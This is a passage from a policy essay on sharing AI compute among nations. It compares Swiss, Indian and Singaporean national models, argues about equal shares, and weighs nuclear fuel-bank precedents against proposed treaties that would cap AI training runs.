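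The case for equality is even weaker in commercial rivalry, because the losing country also benefits. If Upland's software companies use their extra compute to make better accounting programs, Lowland's software companies may lose customers, but Lowland's shops can buy those programs. Companies can also rent compute abroad, which an army at war could not rely on doing.

Health care gives even less support to the positional argument. A tumour found in a Lowland hospital is no less treatable because Upland's hospitals can run a hundred times as many scans. Upland's extra compute may help Lowland's patients if researchers there discover a drug that everyone can use. The Lowland hospital needs enough compute for its own patients.

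Schooling is a less clear case, since Brighouse and Swift treat it as partly positional. A better education for one applicant lowers another's chances of a university place or a job. But most of that competition is within a country, and the students in Port Loko who learned fractions can use them no matter how well students in Zurich do. The exception is remote work, where a programmer in Freetown may be competing with one in Warsaw.

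Negotiators can't divide chips by purpose this neatly, because the same rack can examine X-rays during the day and look for flaws in another country's software at night. If a treaty let Upland have a hundred times as many chips for its hospitals, Upland could also have a hundred times as many AI hackers in an emergency, unless inspectors could see what the chips were running.

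## National models in Switzerland, India and Southeast Asia

Switzerland, India and Singapore were all in the middle group of countries under the diffusion rule, so each could have bought about 50,000 H100s over three years. Each has put public money into a national AI model, and the developers needed far fewer chips than that. The Swiss and Indian teams had about 4,000 each, and the Singaporean team needed about a hundred for its latest version. People in all three countries could already use foreign models, so a national model has to offer something more than access.

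### From scratch or from a foreign model

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained Apertus from scratch with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained the larger of its two versions, which has 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025). That version's main training run took about 6.7 × 10^24 calculations, roughly two thirds of the estimate for V4-Pro.

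India subsidises chips for start-ups through the IndiaAI Mission. The largest allocation went to Sarvam AI, which got 4,096 H100s. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives the cost as ₹246.71 crore (about $28 million), of which the government paid 40%. The allocation lasted six months, according to TICE News' *IndiaAI Mission Powers Sarvam's Open Source Leap in AI*, so it came to about 18 million chip hours.

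Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the company used these chips to train two models from scratch. It trained the larger one, Sarvam 105B, on 12 trillion tokens, and the model uses about 10 billion weights for each token. By the same rule of thumb as for V4-Pro, that training would take only about 600,000 chip hours. The allocation is therefore a poor guide to how much compute the final model needed, since Sarvam also needed chips for experiments, a second model and later training stages.

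AI Singapore, a government-funded research programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *Buy versus Build an LLM* that it trained its first small models from scratch in 2023, partly because the licence for Meta's first Llama model forbade commercial use. Once better models came with looser licences, it began adapting those instead. Lu and Xu's colleagues include people who helped to build SEA-LION and Apertus, so the group knows the projects well but is not neutral about them. *OpenSeal* (2026), a paper on a rival Southeast Asian model, lists Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen among the foundations of later SEA-LION versions.

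The newest version of SEA-LION starts from Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 models. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) reports that the team trained the larger one, which has 120 billion weights, on another 33.5 billion tokens. That took about eight days on 32 H200 chips. A final stage, in which a stronger Nvidia model corrected the new model's answers, used about 112 chips for one day.

| | Apertus 70B | Sarvam 105B | SEA-LION v4.8 120B |
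|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | None | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super |
| Text used by the national team | 15 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens | 33.5 billion tokens |
| Chip hours | About 6 million, for the main run | About 18 million allocated, for all work | About 8,700 |
| Cost of the chips | About $27 million, estimated | About $28 million, for the allocation | About $40,000, estimated |

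Both estimates use the September 2026 rental price of $4.56 an hour for an H200 and leave out staff and failed experiments, which can cost a great deal. Lu and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run. Even so, Singapore adapted a foreign model with several hundred times less compute than Switzerland used, because Nvidia had already paid for the general training.

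### Results in local languages

Apertus translated Romansh, the smallest of Switzerland's four national languages, better than Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model of the same size. Hernández-Cano and colleagues scored each translation from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a human one. Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 when translating the standard written form of Romansh into German. Both scored much lower when translating into Romansh. From German into Sursilvan, a regional variety, Apertus scored 15.2 and Llama 11.9.

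Llama did better on questions about Switzerland, however, answering 74.3% correctly across five languages, compared with 67.2% for Apertus. Google's Gemma 3 27B, less than half the size of Apertus, got 71.0%. Apertus was also far behind in mathematics and coding. Unless they needed an answer in good Romansh, Swiss citizens with questions about local history would have done better with the American models.

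Those tests compared Apertus only with other open models. Liip (2026), a Zurich digital agency, put 20 questions about the city to two chatbots, one running the updated Apertus 1.5 and the other OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna averaged 5.15 out of 6 and Apertus 4.70, and they tied on 12 questions. The comparison isn't quite fair to Apertus, because its chatbot used a weaker search tool and received half as much background text. Liip limited the text because Apertus cost about four times as much per token. But Luna is the smallest model in its family, so the best closed models were probably further ahead.

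AI Singapore tested its Southeast Asian models on its own benchmark, SEA-HELM, which covers language, reasoning, safety and local culture. The larger model improved on Nvidia's original model in all seven languages.

| Language | Nvidia's original | SEA-LION v4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 5.0 | 31.4 |
| Tamil | 21.8 | 56.4 |
| Vietnamese | 55.3 | 70.4 |
| Thai | 56.6 | 68.7 |
| Filipino | 66.9 | 71.0 |
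| Malay | 68.7 | 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 70.8 | 73.1 |

The biggest gains came where the original was weakest, although 31.4 is still a poor score. The smaller SEA-LION model, with 30 billion weights, improved less. It scored 49.0 on Thai culture, compared with 65.6 for one of Nvidia's models of the same size. AI Singapore compared its models only with Nvidia's, so these results don't show whether a Burmese speaker would be better off with SEA-LION or with the best model from Google or Anthropic.

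Sarvam's results are the hardest to interpret. The company translated 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages and had Google's Gemini 3 choose the better of two answers. Sarvam 105B won about 90% of its comparisons. But translated prompts may miss what people in India ask, and other developers use different tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no Indian-language test widely used by the major Indian developers.

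Sarvam 105B did less well on general ability. In an outside test in April, it scored 18 on an index where OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B scored 33 (Artificial Analysis, *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026). Sarvam has since upgraded the model and claims that the new version performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at a much lower price (Kanchwala, *India's Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*).

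### The compute a language needs

A model's tokeniser, the part that cuts text into tokens, affects how much compute each language uses. AI Singapore found that the tokeniser in Nvidia's smaller model cut Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokeniser. Since each token takes compute, a Khmer speaker would need about five times as much compute as with the earlier tokeniser to get the same answer. Equal shares of tokens, as in Altman's proposal, would leave that speaker with far fewer answers.

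AI Singapore kept Nvidia's tokeniser because replacing it would have meant changing parts of the trained model. It suspects that the tokeniser limits the model's performance in Burmese and Tamil. Sarvam designed its own tokeniser for 22 Indian languages and reports that it uses fewer tokens per word than those of other open models. Training from scratch gave India control over the tokeniser, which affects how much compute every later answer takes.

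### Who uses the models

Apertus had passed four million downloads by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* Downloads are a poor measure of use, and the project's community lead knew of about 70 outside deployments. Some do work that people would hesitate to send abroad. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, including its migration office's. The Basel news outlet Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, according to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

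Other organisations have made less use of Apertus. Liip told Swissinfo that it had not yet used the model in client projects. The main version of its chatbot for questions about Zurich runs on OpenAI's model, and a parallel version runs on Apertus.

Sarvam uses its smaller model for its customer-service platform, Samvaad, and its larger one for its assistant, Indus, but gives no user numbers for either. SEA-LION has partners in Thailand and Indonesia who help collect data and train local versions. Their involvement is good evidence of interest from developers, but weaker evidence of how many people use the models.

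### What the countries gained beyond access

Switzerland gained the most control over training data. The Apertus team used only openly available text and left out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even if the text predated the request. The team also removed personal information and published the data and code so that outsiders could check what the model had learned. It designed these rules to satisfy the EU's AI Act. A country that downloads V4-Pro can't remove an author's work from DeepSeek's training data.

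Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that a truly open model has to do without some data, which reduces its abilities. An engineer at a Ticino company that uses Apertus estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. But AI Singapore built one version of SEA-LION on Apertus because of its openness, so a country that wanted transparent training data could get it from a foreign model.

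All three countries also gained trained staff. Lu and colleagues write that Singapore's main motive was to learn how to train language models, and that protecting sensitive data came second. They warn of "capability debt", meaning that countries that put off learning will find it harder to catch up later, even if chips get cheaper. Using a foreign AI service does little to prevent this. Adapting existing models is a much cheaper way to learn than training them from scratch, though AI Singapore's team had done both.

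Each country can also fall back on its own model if a foreign service stops, because nobody can withdraw the weights it holds. Any country with a copy of V4-Pro has the same protection, and V4-Pro is more capable than these models for most purposes. The national models have the added advantage that their developers know how to repair and retrain them. There is less evidence that they increase bargaining power. Lu and colleagues expect domestic skills to help governments deal with foreign suppliers, but they don't give an example of a supplier offering better terms.

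None of these models is wholly national. Researchers at Stanford University found that most products sold as sovereign AI still rest on foreign foundations. SEA-LION clearly does, and even the models trained from scratch needed Nvidia's chips. Nvidia says its engineers also helped build Sarvam's models, using Nvidia's training software. Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned against dependence on foreign models in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Two days later, the Indian columnist Bordoloi (2026) asked in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* whether India had missed its chance in AI.

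Raghavan's warning and his company's offer are less contradictory than they look. If an Indian company runs a Chinese model on chips in India, Beijing can't switch the model off. That may be enough for many customers, even though the company still has no say in how Chinese developers trained it.

SEA-LION, Singapore's national model, also serves people in other countries, for whom it is a foreign model. Malay and Tamil are official languages in Singapore, but most speakers of Burmese, Khmer and Lao live elsewhere. People in Myanmar may get a better model from Singapore than from California, but they have no more right to decide how its developers train it.

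### Seven criteria for buying or building

Lu and colleagues list seven criteria a government should consider before it buys access to a model or builds its own. They count adapting an open model as building, because the government can then hold and change the weights. Singapore is a good test of these criteria because it changed its choice.

| Criterion | Question for the government | Singapore and SEA-LION |
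|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Who sets the model's values and keeps it running in a crisis? | AI Singapore holds the weights, but Nvidia did the original training |
| Privacy, safety and security | Where does sensitive data go? | Agencies can run the model on their own machines |
| Cost | What will it cost to start, to run and to switch? | Adapting is cheap, but running large models is not |
| Economic and regional development | Will it help local industry or regional standing? | Partners in Thailand and Indonesia build on it |
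| Resources and sustainability | Are there enough staff, chips, data and power? | Too little legally usable text to train a large model from scratch |
| National fit | Does it suit local languages, culture and law? | Many foreign models are weak in the region's smaller languages |
| Changing costs and abilities | Could the best choice soon be different? | From scratch in 2023, by adaptation since |

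Most of these considerations favour adapting a foreign model. For Singapore, this gives better language coverage than buying access and costs a small fraction of what training a model from scratch would. AI Singapore cut its largest model from 70 billion weights to 27 billion in version 4 because users in the region preferred models that were cheaper to run.

Sovereignty is the main consideration on the other side. Ministers who cared most about who chose the original training data would need to train a model from scratch, as Switzerland did, or at least build on Apertus. Lu and colleagues reasonably let governments decide how much each criterion matters, so two governments could apply the same list to the same facts and disagree.

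Building locally also doesn't guarantee a good fit. Lu and colleagues describe a legal chatbot that New York City developed for more than $600,000 and shut down because its advice was unreliable. They suggest a government may do better to buy a strong model and have it answer from a controlled set of local documents. Liip's chatbot for questions about Zurich works much like this.

### Securing the frontier instead

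A government could focus on securing access to the best foreign models rather than trying to own everything. On this view, a national model that is two years out of date gives a country control over the wrong thing. A ministry defending the power grid needs the model that finds the most flaws, whoever trained it. Apertus's main training run may have cost $27 million, which could have gone towards contracts with several suppliers, local hosting, and staff who know how to test what they buy.

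Even people who build national models accept part of this. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Neither Switzerland nor Singapore requires its agencies to use the national model. Lu and colleagues say that a government is unlikely to win users in fields that a few companies already dominate, and does better where local knowledge or public trust is needed.

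Access to frontier models is only as secure as the contract and the governments behind it. The order against Fable 5 left a contract with Anthropic of little use for 19 days. Governments can reasonably use foreign models where quality matters most and their own where they can't risk sending data abroad or losing the service. The World Bank's warning that sovereignty can become a development trap is a weak objection to a project that needs 8,700 chip hours, but a stronger one to a country that buys thousands of chips to train a model from scratch when an adapted one would do.

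### Does self-determination need an equal share?

Epoch AI's figures imply that the world has about twenty million H100-equivalents. An equal split among 193 countries would give each about 100,000. The Apertus team used at most 4,096 chips at once, or about 4% of an equal share. If that was enough for Switzerland to train a useful model of its own, it is hard to see why its self-determination would require a full share.

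If chips were divided by population instead, Tuvalu would get about 24, too few to train a model like Apertus, and India would get about 3.5 million. But India doesn't need a training run 140,000 times as large as Tuvalu's to control its own model, because training a model takes the same amount of compute however many people use it. In about two weeks, Tuvalu's chips could supply the 8,700 chip-hours that SEA-LION took, though they might not have enough memory for a model that large. The compute a country needs for self-determination depends on what it wants to make, and neither equal shares per country nor equal shares per person take that into account.

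The American philosopher John Rawls defended a similar limit on what countries owe one another. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that well-governed peoples have a duty to help societies that lack the means to govern themselves decently. The duty ends once a society can do so, even if it is still fairly poor. Rawls imagined two countries that start with the same wealth. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a slower, more pastoral life, and some decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to benefit the second, since both had been free to choose.

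In 2026, this duty would require little AI compute, because most countries run their courts, schools and tax offices without a model of their own. It would require more if a government could no longer run these institutions properly without AI that it controlled. Even then, a rich country would only have to help a poorer one until it could run them properly.

David Miller, a British philosopher who defends national self-determination, argues against equality between nations in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). One of his objections is that nations value different things, so there is no neutral way to measure whether their resources are equal. Switzerland put effort into lawful data, and Singapore into languages that few companies serve. A treaty that counted only chips would leave out much of what each country valued.

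Miller also objects that nations that start out equal will become unequal over time if they make different decisions. To restore equality, someone would have to keep taking from the nation that had saved or invested, and its decisions would count for less. Suppose Lowland sells its chips to build clinics and Upland keeps its own. A rule that gave Lowland half of Upland's chips ten years later would not respect either country's choice.

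Egalitarians can answer that few countries chose their present position. Indians did not choose to have less compute than the United States, and a child in Lowland had no part in selling the country's chips. This is a strong reply to the claim that existing inequalities are fair, but a weaker argument about self-determination, because a country can be treated unjustly and still have enough compute to run its own affairs.

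A more direct reply is that what counts as "enough" rises as the best models improve. Abecassis and colleagues projected that the cost of the leading training run would grow sixfold between 2026 and 2028. A minimum set at 1% of that cost would rise from $11 million to $66 million, so a country that could afford a project like Apertus today might fall below the minimum in two years. Sarvam already seems to be under this pressure. Kanchwala's *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* reports that the company plans a model with more than a trillion weights, roughly ten times as many as Sarvam 105B.

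Users' expectations rise as well. Lu and colleagues warn that people will leave a government's model if it falls too far behind commercial ones. Even if a national model would have seemed remarkable three years earlier, it does little for self-determination if nobody uses it.

This shows that a fixed minimum of compute would be a mistake, but a minimum that rises every year can still be far below an equal share. The need also rises faster for some purposes than for others. Ticino's migration office can keep translating the same documents with the same model, whatever new models OpenAI trains. Military and cyber rivalry is the exception, because a country may need nearly as much compute as its rival to have enough.

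A global compute cap would strengthen the egalitarian case in another way. Rawls thought a decently governed people had no good reason to feel inferior to a richer one, partly because it could save more or borrow to catch up. Under a cap, Lowland could save for decades and still have no right to train a larger model. Rawls's argument for stopping at "enough" would then apply only if Lowland could buy or borrow part of another country's share, or if negotiators raised the minimum as models improved. If the treaty allowed neither, Lowland would have good reason to ask for an equal share from the start.

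## Nuclear fuel guarantees and proposed treaties that cap AI

A treaty that capped AI could offer countries a guaranteed AI service instead of a right to train models. Governments have argued for decades over a similar offer in nuclear power, in which countries would be guaranteed reactor fuel instead of enriching uranium themselves. One government agreed to give up enrichment, and others refused. When states eventually set up an international fuel guarantee, they did not require countries to give up enrichment to use it.

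### Article IV and the enrichment problem

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five already had nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament, while the rest promised not to acquire any. Under Article IV, every party keeps an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy as long as it respects the treaty's limits on weapons. Horner explains in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan* that the article also gives parties a right to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article IV doesn't mention enrichment, so governments disagree about whether the right includes it.

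Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. Enrichment raises that share to between 3% and 5% for most power reactors and to about 90% for weapons. The same machines can do both. By the standard formula, a plant that has enriched uranium to 5% has already done about 70% of the work of reaching 90%, assuming the waste still contains 0.3% uranium-235. A government may therefore build a plant for peaceful purposes that later lets its successors make weapons-grade uranium quickly.

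### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA finished stocking this fuel bank in December 2019 and says the uranium could power a large city for three years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million in 2006 if governments added $100 million, as Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan*.

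The IAEA's Director General decides whether a request meets conditions that the agency's 35-member board approved in advance. The IAEA lists five.

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply to a nuclear power plant.
- The country can't get the uranium from the market, another state or anyone else.
- The agency's latest report found that the country had not diverted any declared nuclear material.
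- The board is not considering any problem with inspections in that country.
- The country has an agreement that lets the agency apply its inspections to the uranium it receives.

The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank. It may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors, and it needs the agency's permission to enrich the uranium further or pass it on.

The plant told Kazakh media that nobody had requested any of the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. That could be a sign of success, because a reserve can reassure countries without releasing anything. But it also means no real dispute has tested the conditions.

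The bank also covers only one step in making fuel. Trend points out that few countries can turn the uranium into fuel rods, and that a country drawing on the reserve has no guarantee that any of them will make the rods for it. A country with a model's weights but no chips would have the same problem.

Some early supporters of fuel banks wanted recipients to give up enrichment in exchange. Many developing countries objected. In December 2010 the board voted 28 to none, with six abstentions, for a plan which says that receiving fuel "shall not require giving up the right" to a national fuel industry. A year earlier, eight countries had voted against a similar Russian reserve, although that resolution also protected their rights. American lobbying and changes in the board's membership may explain some of the difference. States accepted the guarantee as an addition to their right to enrich, not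 as a replacement for it.

### One state that gave up enrichment and two that refused

The United Arab Emirates did choose to forgo enriching uranium at home and planned to buy fuel from reliable foreign suppliers instead. Its government announced this in a 2008 policy paper, citing concern that enrichment technology could be used for military purposes. It made the promise not to enrich binding in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. A South Korean group has since built four reactors there.

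The UAE could ask to renegotiate its terms if Washington ever gave better ones to another Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons. Its government seems to have minded lacking an enrichment plant less than accepting limits that its neighbours might escape. It relied on contracts and a powerful partner because the fuel bank, to which it gave $10 million, opened ten years later.

Brazil chose to enrich uranium, and in 2006 it opened a plant at Resende to supply its own reactors and eventually foreign customers, according to Morrison's *Brazil's Nuclear Ambitions, Past and Present*. An American diplomatic cable, US Embassy Brasilia's *Cablegate* (2009), reports a conversation with Fabio Simao Alves, a Brazilian foreign ministry official, in which Brazil's "redline" was that fuel banks must not interfere with its right to enrich.

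Alves also doubted that the banks would help anyone. He asked what a country could do that would make every supplier cut it off without the United Nations (UN) doing the same. Iran and North Korea, the obvious examples, would not have qualified. He said the banks looked "designed not to work". His doubt is reasonable, because a country in a serious political dispute with its suppliers may also have an unresolved problem with the inspectors. The banks work best for a country that has lost its fuel supply through no fault of its own.

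Carnegie Endowment (2007) reports that interruptions in fuel supply to Brazil in 1974 and Iran in 1979 also strengthened both countries' decisions to enrich. It estimates that domestic enrichment makes economic sense only from about 10 gigawatts of nuclear power. Brazil had two reactors totaling about 2 gigawatts when it opened Resende, so it was probably paying extra for security, or for the roughly eight more reactors it hoped to build. The UAE's four reactors total about 5.6 gigawatts, also below that threshold, but the country had never suffered such an interruption.

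Brazil also treats the matter as one of equal standing, which a cheaper or more reliable supply of fuel wouldn't provide. In a statement published by the United Nations (2015), its government said all countries have an "equal, inalienable and sovereign right" to peaceful nuclear energy.

Iran had tried relying on foreign enrichment in the 1970s, when the Shah's government bought an indirect 10% stake in Eurodif, an enrichment company based in France, but it never received any enriched uranium from the company. Since then Iranian governments have insisted on enriching at home. They still did in June 2026, during talks to end a war that began with American and Israeli strikes, according to AFP's *Iran insists on nuclear enrichment under any deal with US*. Press TV's *Iran mission rejects arbitrary caps on ‘inalienable’ right to enrichment* (2026) reports that Iran's mission in Vienna argued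 in December that neither the NPT nor any other binding agreement limits enrichment to 3%.

These refusals don't prove that guarantees fail, because a government that wants the option of building a bomb will refuse even a perfect fuel guarantee. Iran has a stockpile enriched close to weapons grade, according to Dawn's *Kazakhstan open to taking Iran’s uranium stockpile, IAEA chief tells FT* (2026), and ordinary power reactors don't need such uranium. Some governments may likewise want to train AI for military reasons, which no promise of civilian access could satisfy.

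### Stockpiling uranium and stockpiling a model

Running a model doesn't use it up the way running a reactor uses up fuel. Filling a typical reactor from empty takes 60 to 80 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, so the bank in Kazakhstan could fill one. If two countries needed a full load at once, one would have to wait. A single reserve copy of V4-Pro could serve a hundred countries at once if each had enough chips. The copy would also cost less to keep, since it fits on a one-terabyte drive, while the fuel bank's donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until 2036.

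In other ways, uranium is easier to guarantee than AI models. Uranium enriched to 4% is much the same whoever produced it, but two models can differ in ability, how well they handle a language and what they refuse to do. A model can also become outdated when a rival develops a better one, which doesn't happen with uranium.

The largest difference is how dangerous the finished product is. Reactor fuel can't explode like a bomb, and a country would need an enrichment plant to make a weapon from it. A powerful model may be able to help with a cyberattack as soon as it arrives. Its recipient can copy it and may be able to remove its safeguards with far less equipment than it took to train. Easy copying therefore makes a guaranteed supply of AI simpler to provide but harder to control.

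American policy advisers have suggested offering other countries AI services so that they want less compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research institute, advised the US government to support useful AI applications "to reduce demand for sovereign frontier compute". The UAE may be harder to persuade this time. An Abu Dhabi institute trained its own large model, Falcon 180B, in 2023, and CNAS also recommends safeguards to stop Gulf states overtaking the United States in compute.

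### Chips for Peace

In *Chips for Peace*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe (2024) proposed a similar exchange, named after President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The United States and its allies would regulate their own advanced AI, share its benefits, and keep advanced chips and dangerous models from states that refused to join. Most states could join if they accepted the rules.

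O'Keefe's proposal would set no fixed cap on model training. Companies in member states could keep building the most powerful models if they met common safety standards. Poorer members could choose among cheap access to those models, help adapting them, chips reserved for running them, training for local staff, and cash. O'Keefe presents these benefits partly as compensation for the burdens of regulation and of keeping the technology from outsiders.

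States that gain most from AI "would be obligated to contribute", but O'Keefe doesn't say how much. He concedes that "we are far from understanding" what a just scheme would look like. Recipients would help write the terms. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries think the IAEA's programmes for sharing nuclear benefits have fallen short.

Belfield (2024) proposes a related plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, with chips as the main reward for joining. Only countries with certified AI regulation could import the most advanced chips. An international agency would check safeguards and promote access and benefit sharing. But in one of Belfield's scenarios, the United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, so a country that imports chips might still have no part in making the leading models.

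### Miotti's treaty

Andrea Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, drafted a treaty with a much stricter limit. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) proposes that states ban AI systems trained with more than 10^24 calculations. The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so V4-Pro, trained with about 10^25, would be illegal to run anywhere.

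No country could train above the limit. States would negotiate to create an international agency to research powerful systems. The agency could lift the limit once it had "compelling evidence" that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Miotti leaves open how states would vote in this agency, which matters greatly if it becomes the only body allowed to work on the most advanced AI.

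Other countries would receive the benefits of "safe and beneficial" AI. The one-sentence article on this would commit states only "to collaborate in good-faith" on ways to distribute the benefits globally. It sets no amount or deadline, and no country could easily prove that another had broken the promise.

The nuclear-weapon states made a similar promise to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Brazil's legislature approved joining the NPT in 1998 on the understanding that those states would take effective measures toward disarmament. In 2015, Brazil's government was still calling for an end to the treaty's "built-in asymmetry". Countries with that experience might want a schedule of payments in an AI treaty, or a right to withdraw if they didn't receive the benefits.

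### The 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, thinks artificial superintelligence would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. Its detailed draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations but let people keep using existing models, including those above that limit.

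Training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 floating-point operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The estimates below use the same rules of thumb as before.

| Training run | Calculations | If a team repeated it under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION v4.8, adapting Nvidia's model | about 10^22 | Close to the level where approval becomes necessary |
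| Sarvam 105B, from scratch | about 7 × 10^23 | Inspectors would have to approve it |
| Apertus 70B, from scratch | 6.7 × 10^24 | Banned |
| V4-Pro, from scratch | about 10^25 | Banned |

Singapore could therefore keep adapting foreign models, but the Swiss team could not train a successor to Apertus on the same scale. The technical body that runs the agreement could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine, though the United States or China could veto them. Those two countries would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could later admit others.

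Members would gain the right to own and buy AI chips. Transfers between members would have a "presumption of approval", and transfers to non-members a "presumption of denial". These terms are more definite than Miotti's sentence on benefits, but they permit members to buy chips without guaranteeing a supply. The wider promise is in the preamble, where the parties are only "seeking to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. The articles on governance, training and chips don't require any member to give another a model, inference capacity or money.

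The Executive Council could also limit how many AI chips the world makes each year. If it did, the presumption of approval wouldn't help a poor country that richer members had outbid for chips.

### What a country gives up under a cap

Without a cap, a country excluded by others can still try to build its own AI. It can save money, find partners, hire researchers, or wait for training to get cheaper. The World Bank advises countries to adopt AI now and consider building it later, but a country that accepts a cap gives up the option to build it later.

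The loss matters even to a country that would probably never have trained a leading model. Before a cap, Upland can't charge Lowland much more for AI than Lowland would pay to develop its own. If developing a substitute would cost $50 million a year, Lowland can refuse to pay $200 million. Once Lowland has promised not to train a substitute, it no longer has that alternative. Other suppliers and free older models would still limit prices somewhat, but Lowland would have less bargaining power than before.

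Refusing to join a treaty that caps AI might not leave a country free to exceed the cap. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues want to prevent the AI equivalent. Under their proposal, members would deny chips to states outside the agreement and could use sanctions, or stronger measures if necessary, to stop dangerous projects there. A country that joins under that pressure has a better claim to decent terms than one that chose freely among several offers.

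Supporters of a cap can answer that if training a larger model could kill everyone, nobody has a right to do it, and nobody deserves payment for holding back. Lowland's people would also gain as much safety from the cap as Upland's. This is a good reason to reject an equal right to build superintelligence.

It is a weaker reason to offer Lowland nothing. Nobody knows which models would be dangerous, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low. Some of the training runs they would ban, such as one for a successor to Apertus, would probably be harmless and useful. The United States and China would also enter the agreement with the best existing models and most of the chips. A ban on everyone would keep them ahead for as long as it lasted, and they would also administer it.

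Lowland could fairly ask for three things in return. Assured access would replace the services it might have built for itself. A vote on the limits and exceptions would make up for some of its lost control. Compensation would cover the income and industry it had given up, though negotiators would find it very hard to agree on what a model that was never trained would have earned. Access is the easiest to specify, but a government like Brazil's, which cares about equal standing, would probably care more about the vote.

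### Holding the weights in escrow

A credible guarantee of access could start with the developer depositing a copy of the model's weights with an independent body, which would release it if the service stopped without good reason. Companies already use this arrangement, called escrow, to protect customers if a software supplier goes bankrupt. The developer would also have to deposit each new version and the software needed to run it, and outsiders would have to test that the copy worked.

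A cap would make the deposit more useful because the deposited copy would go out of date more slowly. If nobody is allowed to train a larger model, today's best model may remain among the most capable for years, especially if the parties also restrict research into better methods, as Scher and colleagues propose.

The security objection is that every extra copy is another target for thieves. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had yet reached the third of five security levels set out by RAND, an American research institute. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff but not a determined state. An escrow body would need much stronger security. It could encrypt the weights and divide the key among, say, five institutions in different countries, so that unlocking the model would require any three of them.

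Encryption no longer protects the weights once they are released. O'Keefe warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and weights it had received, which, unlike reactor fuel, are not consumed by use. The escrow body could reduce this risk by running the model for the recipient without handing over the weights, or by releasing only models that independent testers considered safe to publish. In the first case the recipient would still depend on a service, and in the second it might not get the model it most wanted.

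### Chips in the recipient's territory

The recipient would also need chips in its own territory to run the released weights, preferably with local staff and enough spare parts to last through a dispute.

A modest amount of compute would not cost the leading countries much. Lowland has 800 chips for ten million people. Giving the roughly 6.5 billion people outside the United States and China the same number per person would take about 520,000 chips, or 2.6% of the world's AI compute, and cost about $21 billion a year at the September 2026 rental price. Only one person in a thousand could use the model at any moment, so this would be enough for hospitals and ministries in a crisis but not for everyday use by everyone.

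The security objection is that chips bought for inference can also train models. 800 chips, each doing 350 trillion useful calculations a second, would reach the 10^24 limit in about 41 days. Scher and colleagues suggest having inspectors watch how operators use the chips and connecting the chips through slow cables, since training needs much faster links than inference does. Both measures could work without giving the supplier a way to switch the chips off.

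The proposal also suggests mechanisms that would let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it couldn't verify how a country was using them. That would deter cheating, but it would bring back the original problem, because a council that initially consists of two governments could shut down Lowland's emergency capacity from abroad.

Scher and colleagues would leave small groups of chips unmonitored, provided they had no more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power and less than 1,280 gigabytes of memory. The eight H200 chips that run one copy of V4-Pro have 1,128 gigabytes, so a hospital could keep one such machine outside the monitored system, but two in the same building would exceed the memory limit.

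### Several suppliers and a shared decision

Besides the fuel bank, Russia and the United States each keep their own reserve, and Britain has led a proposal for a promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts. The British approach would suit AI well. A government would agree in advance to stop its companies from serving a foreign customer only for a few listed reasons. With such a promise, foreign users of Fable 5 could at least have asked whether the American order fitted one of the listed reasons.

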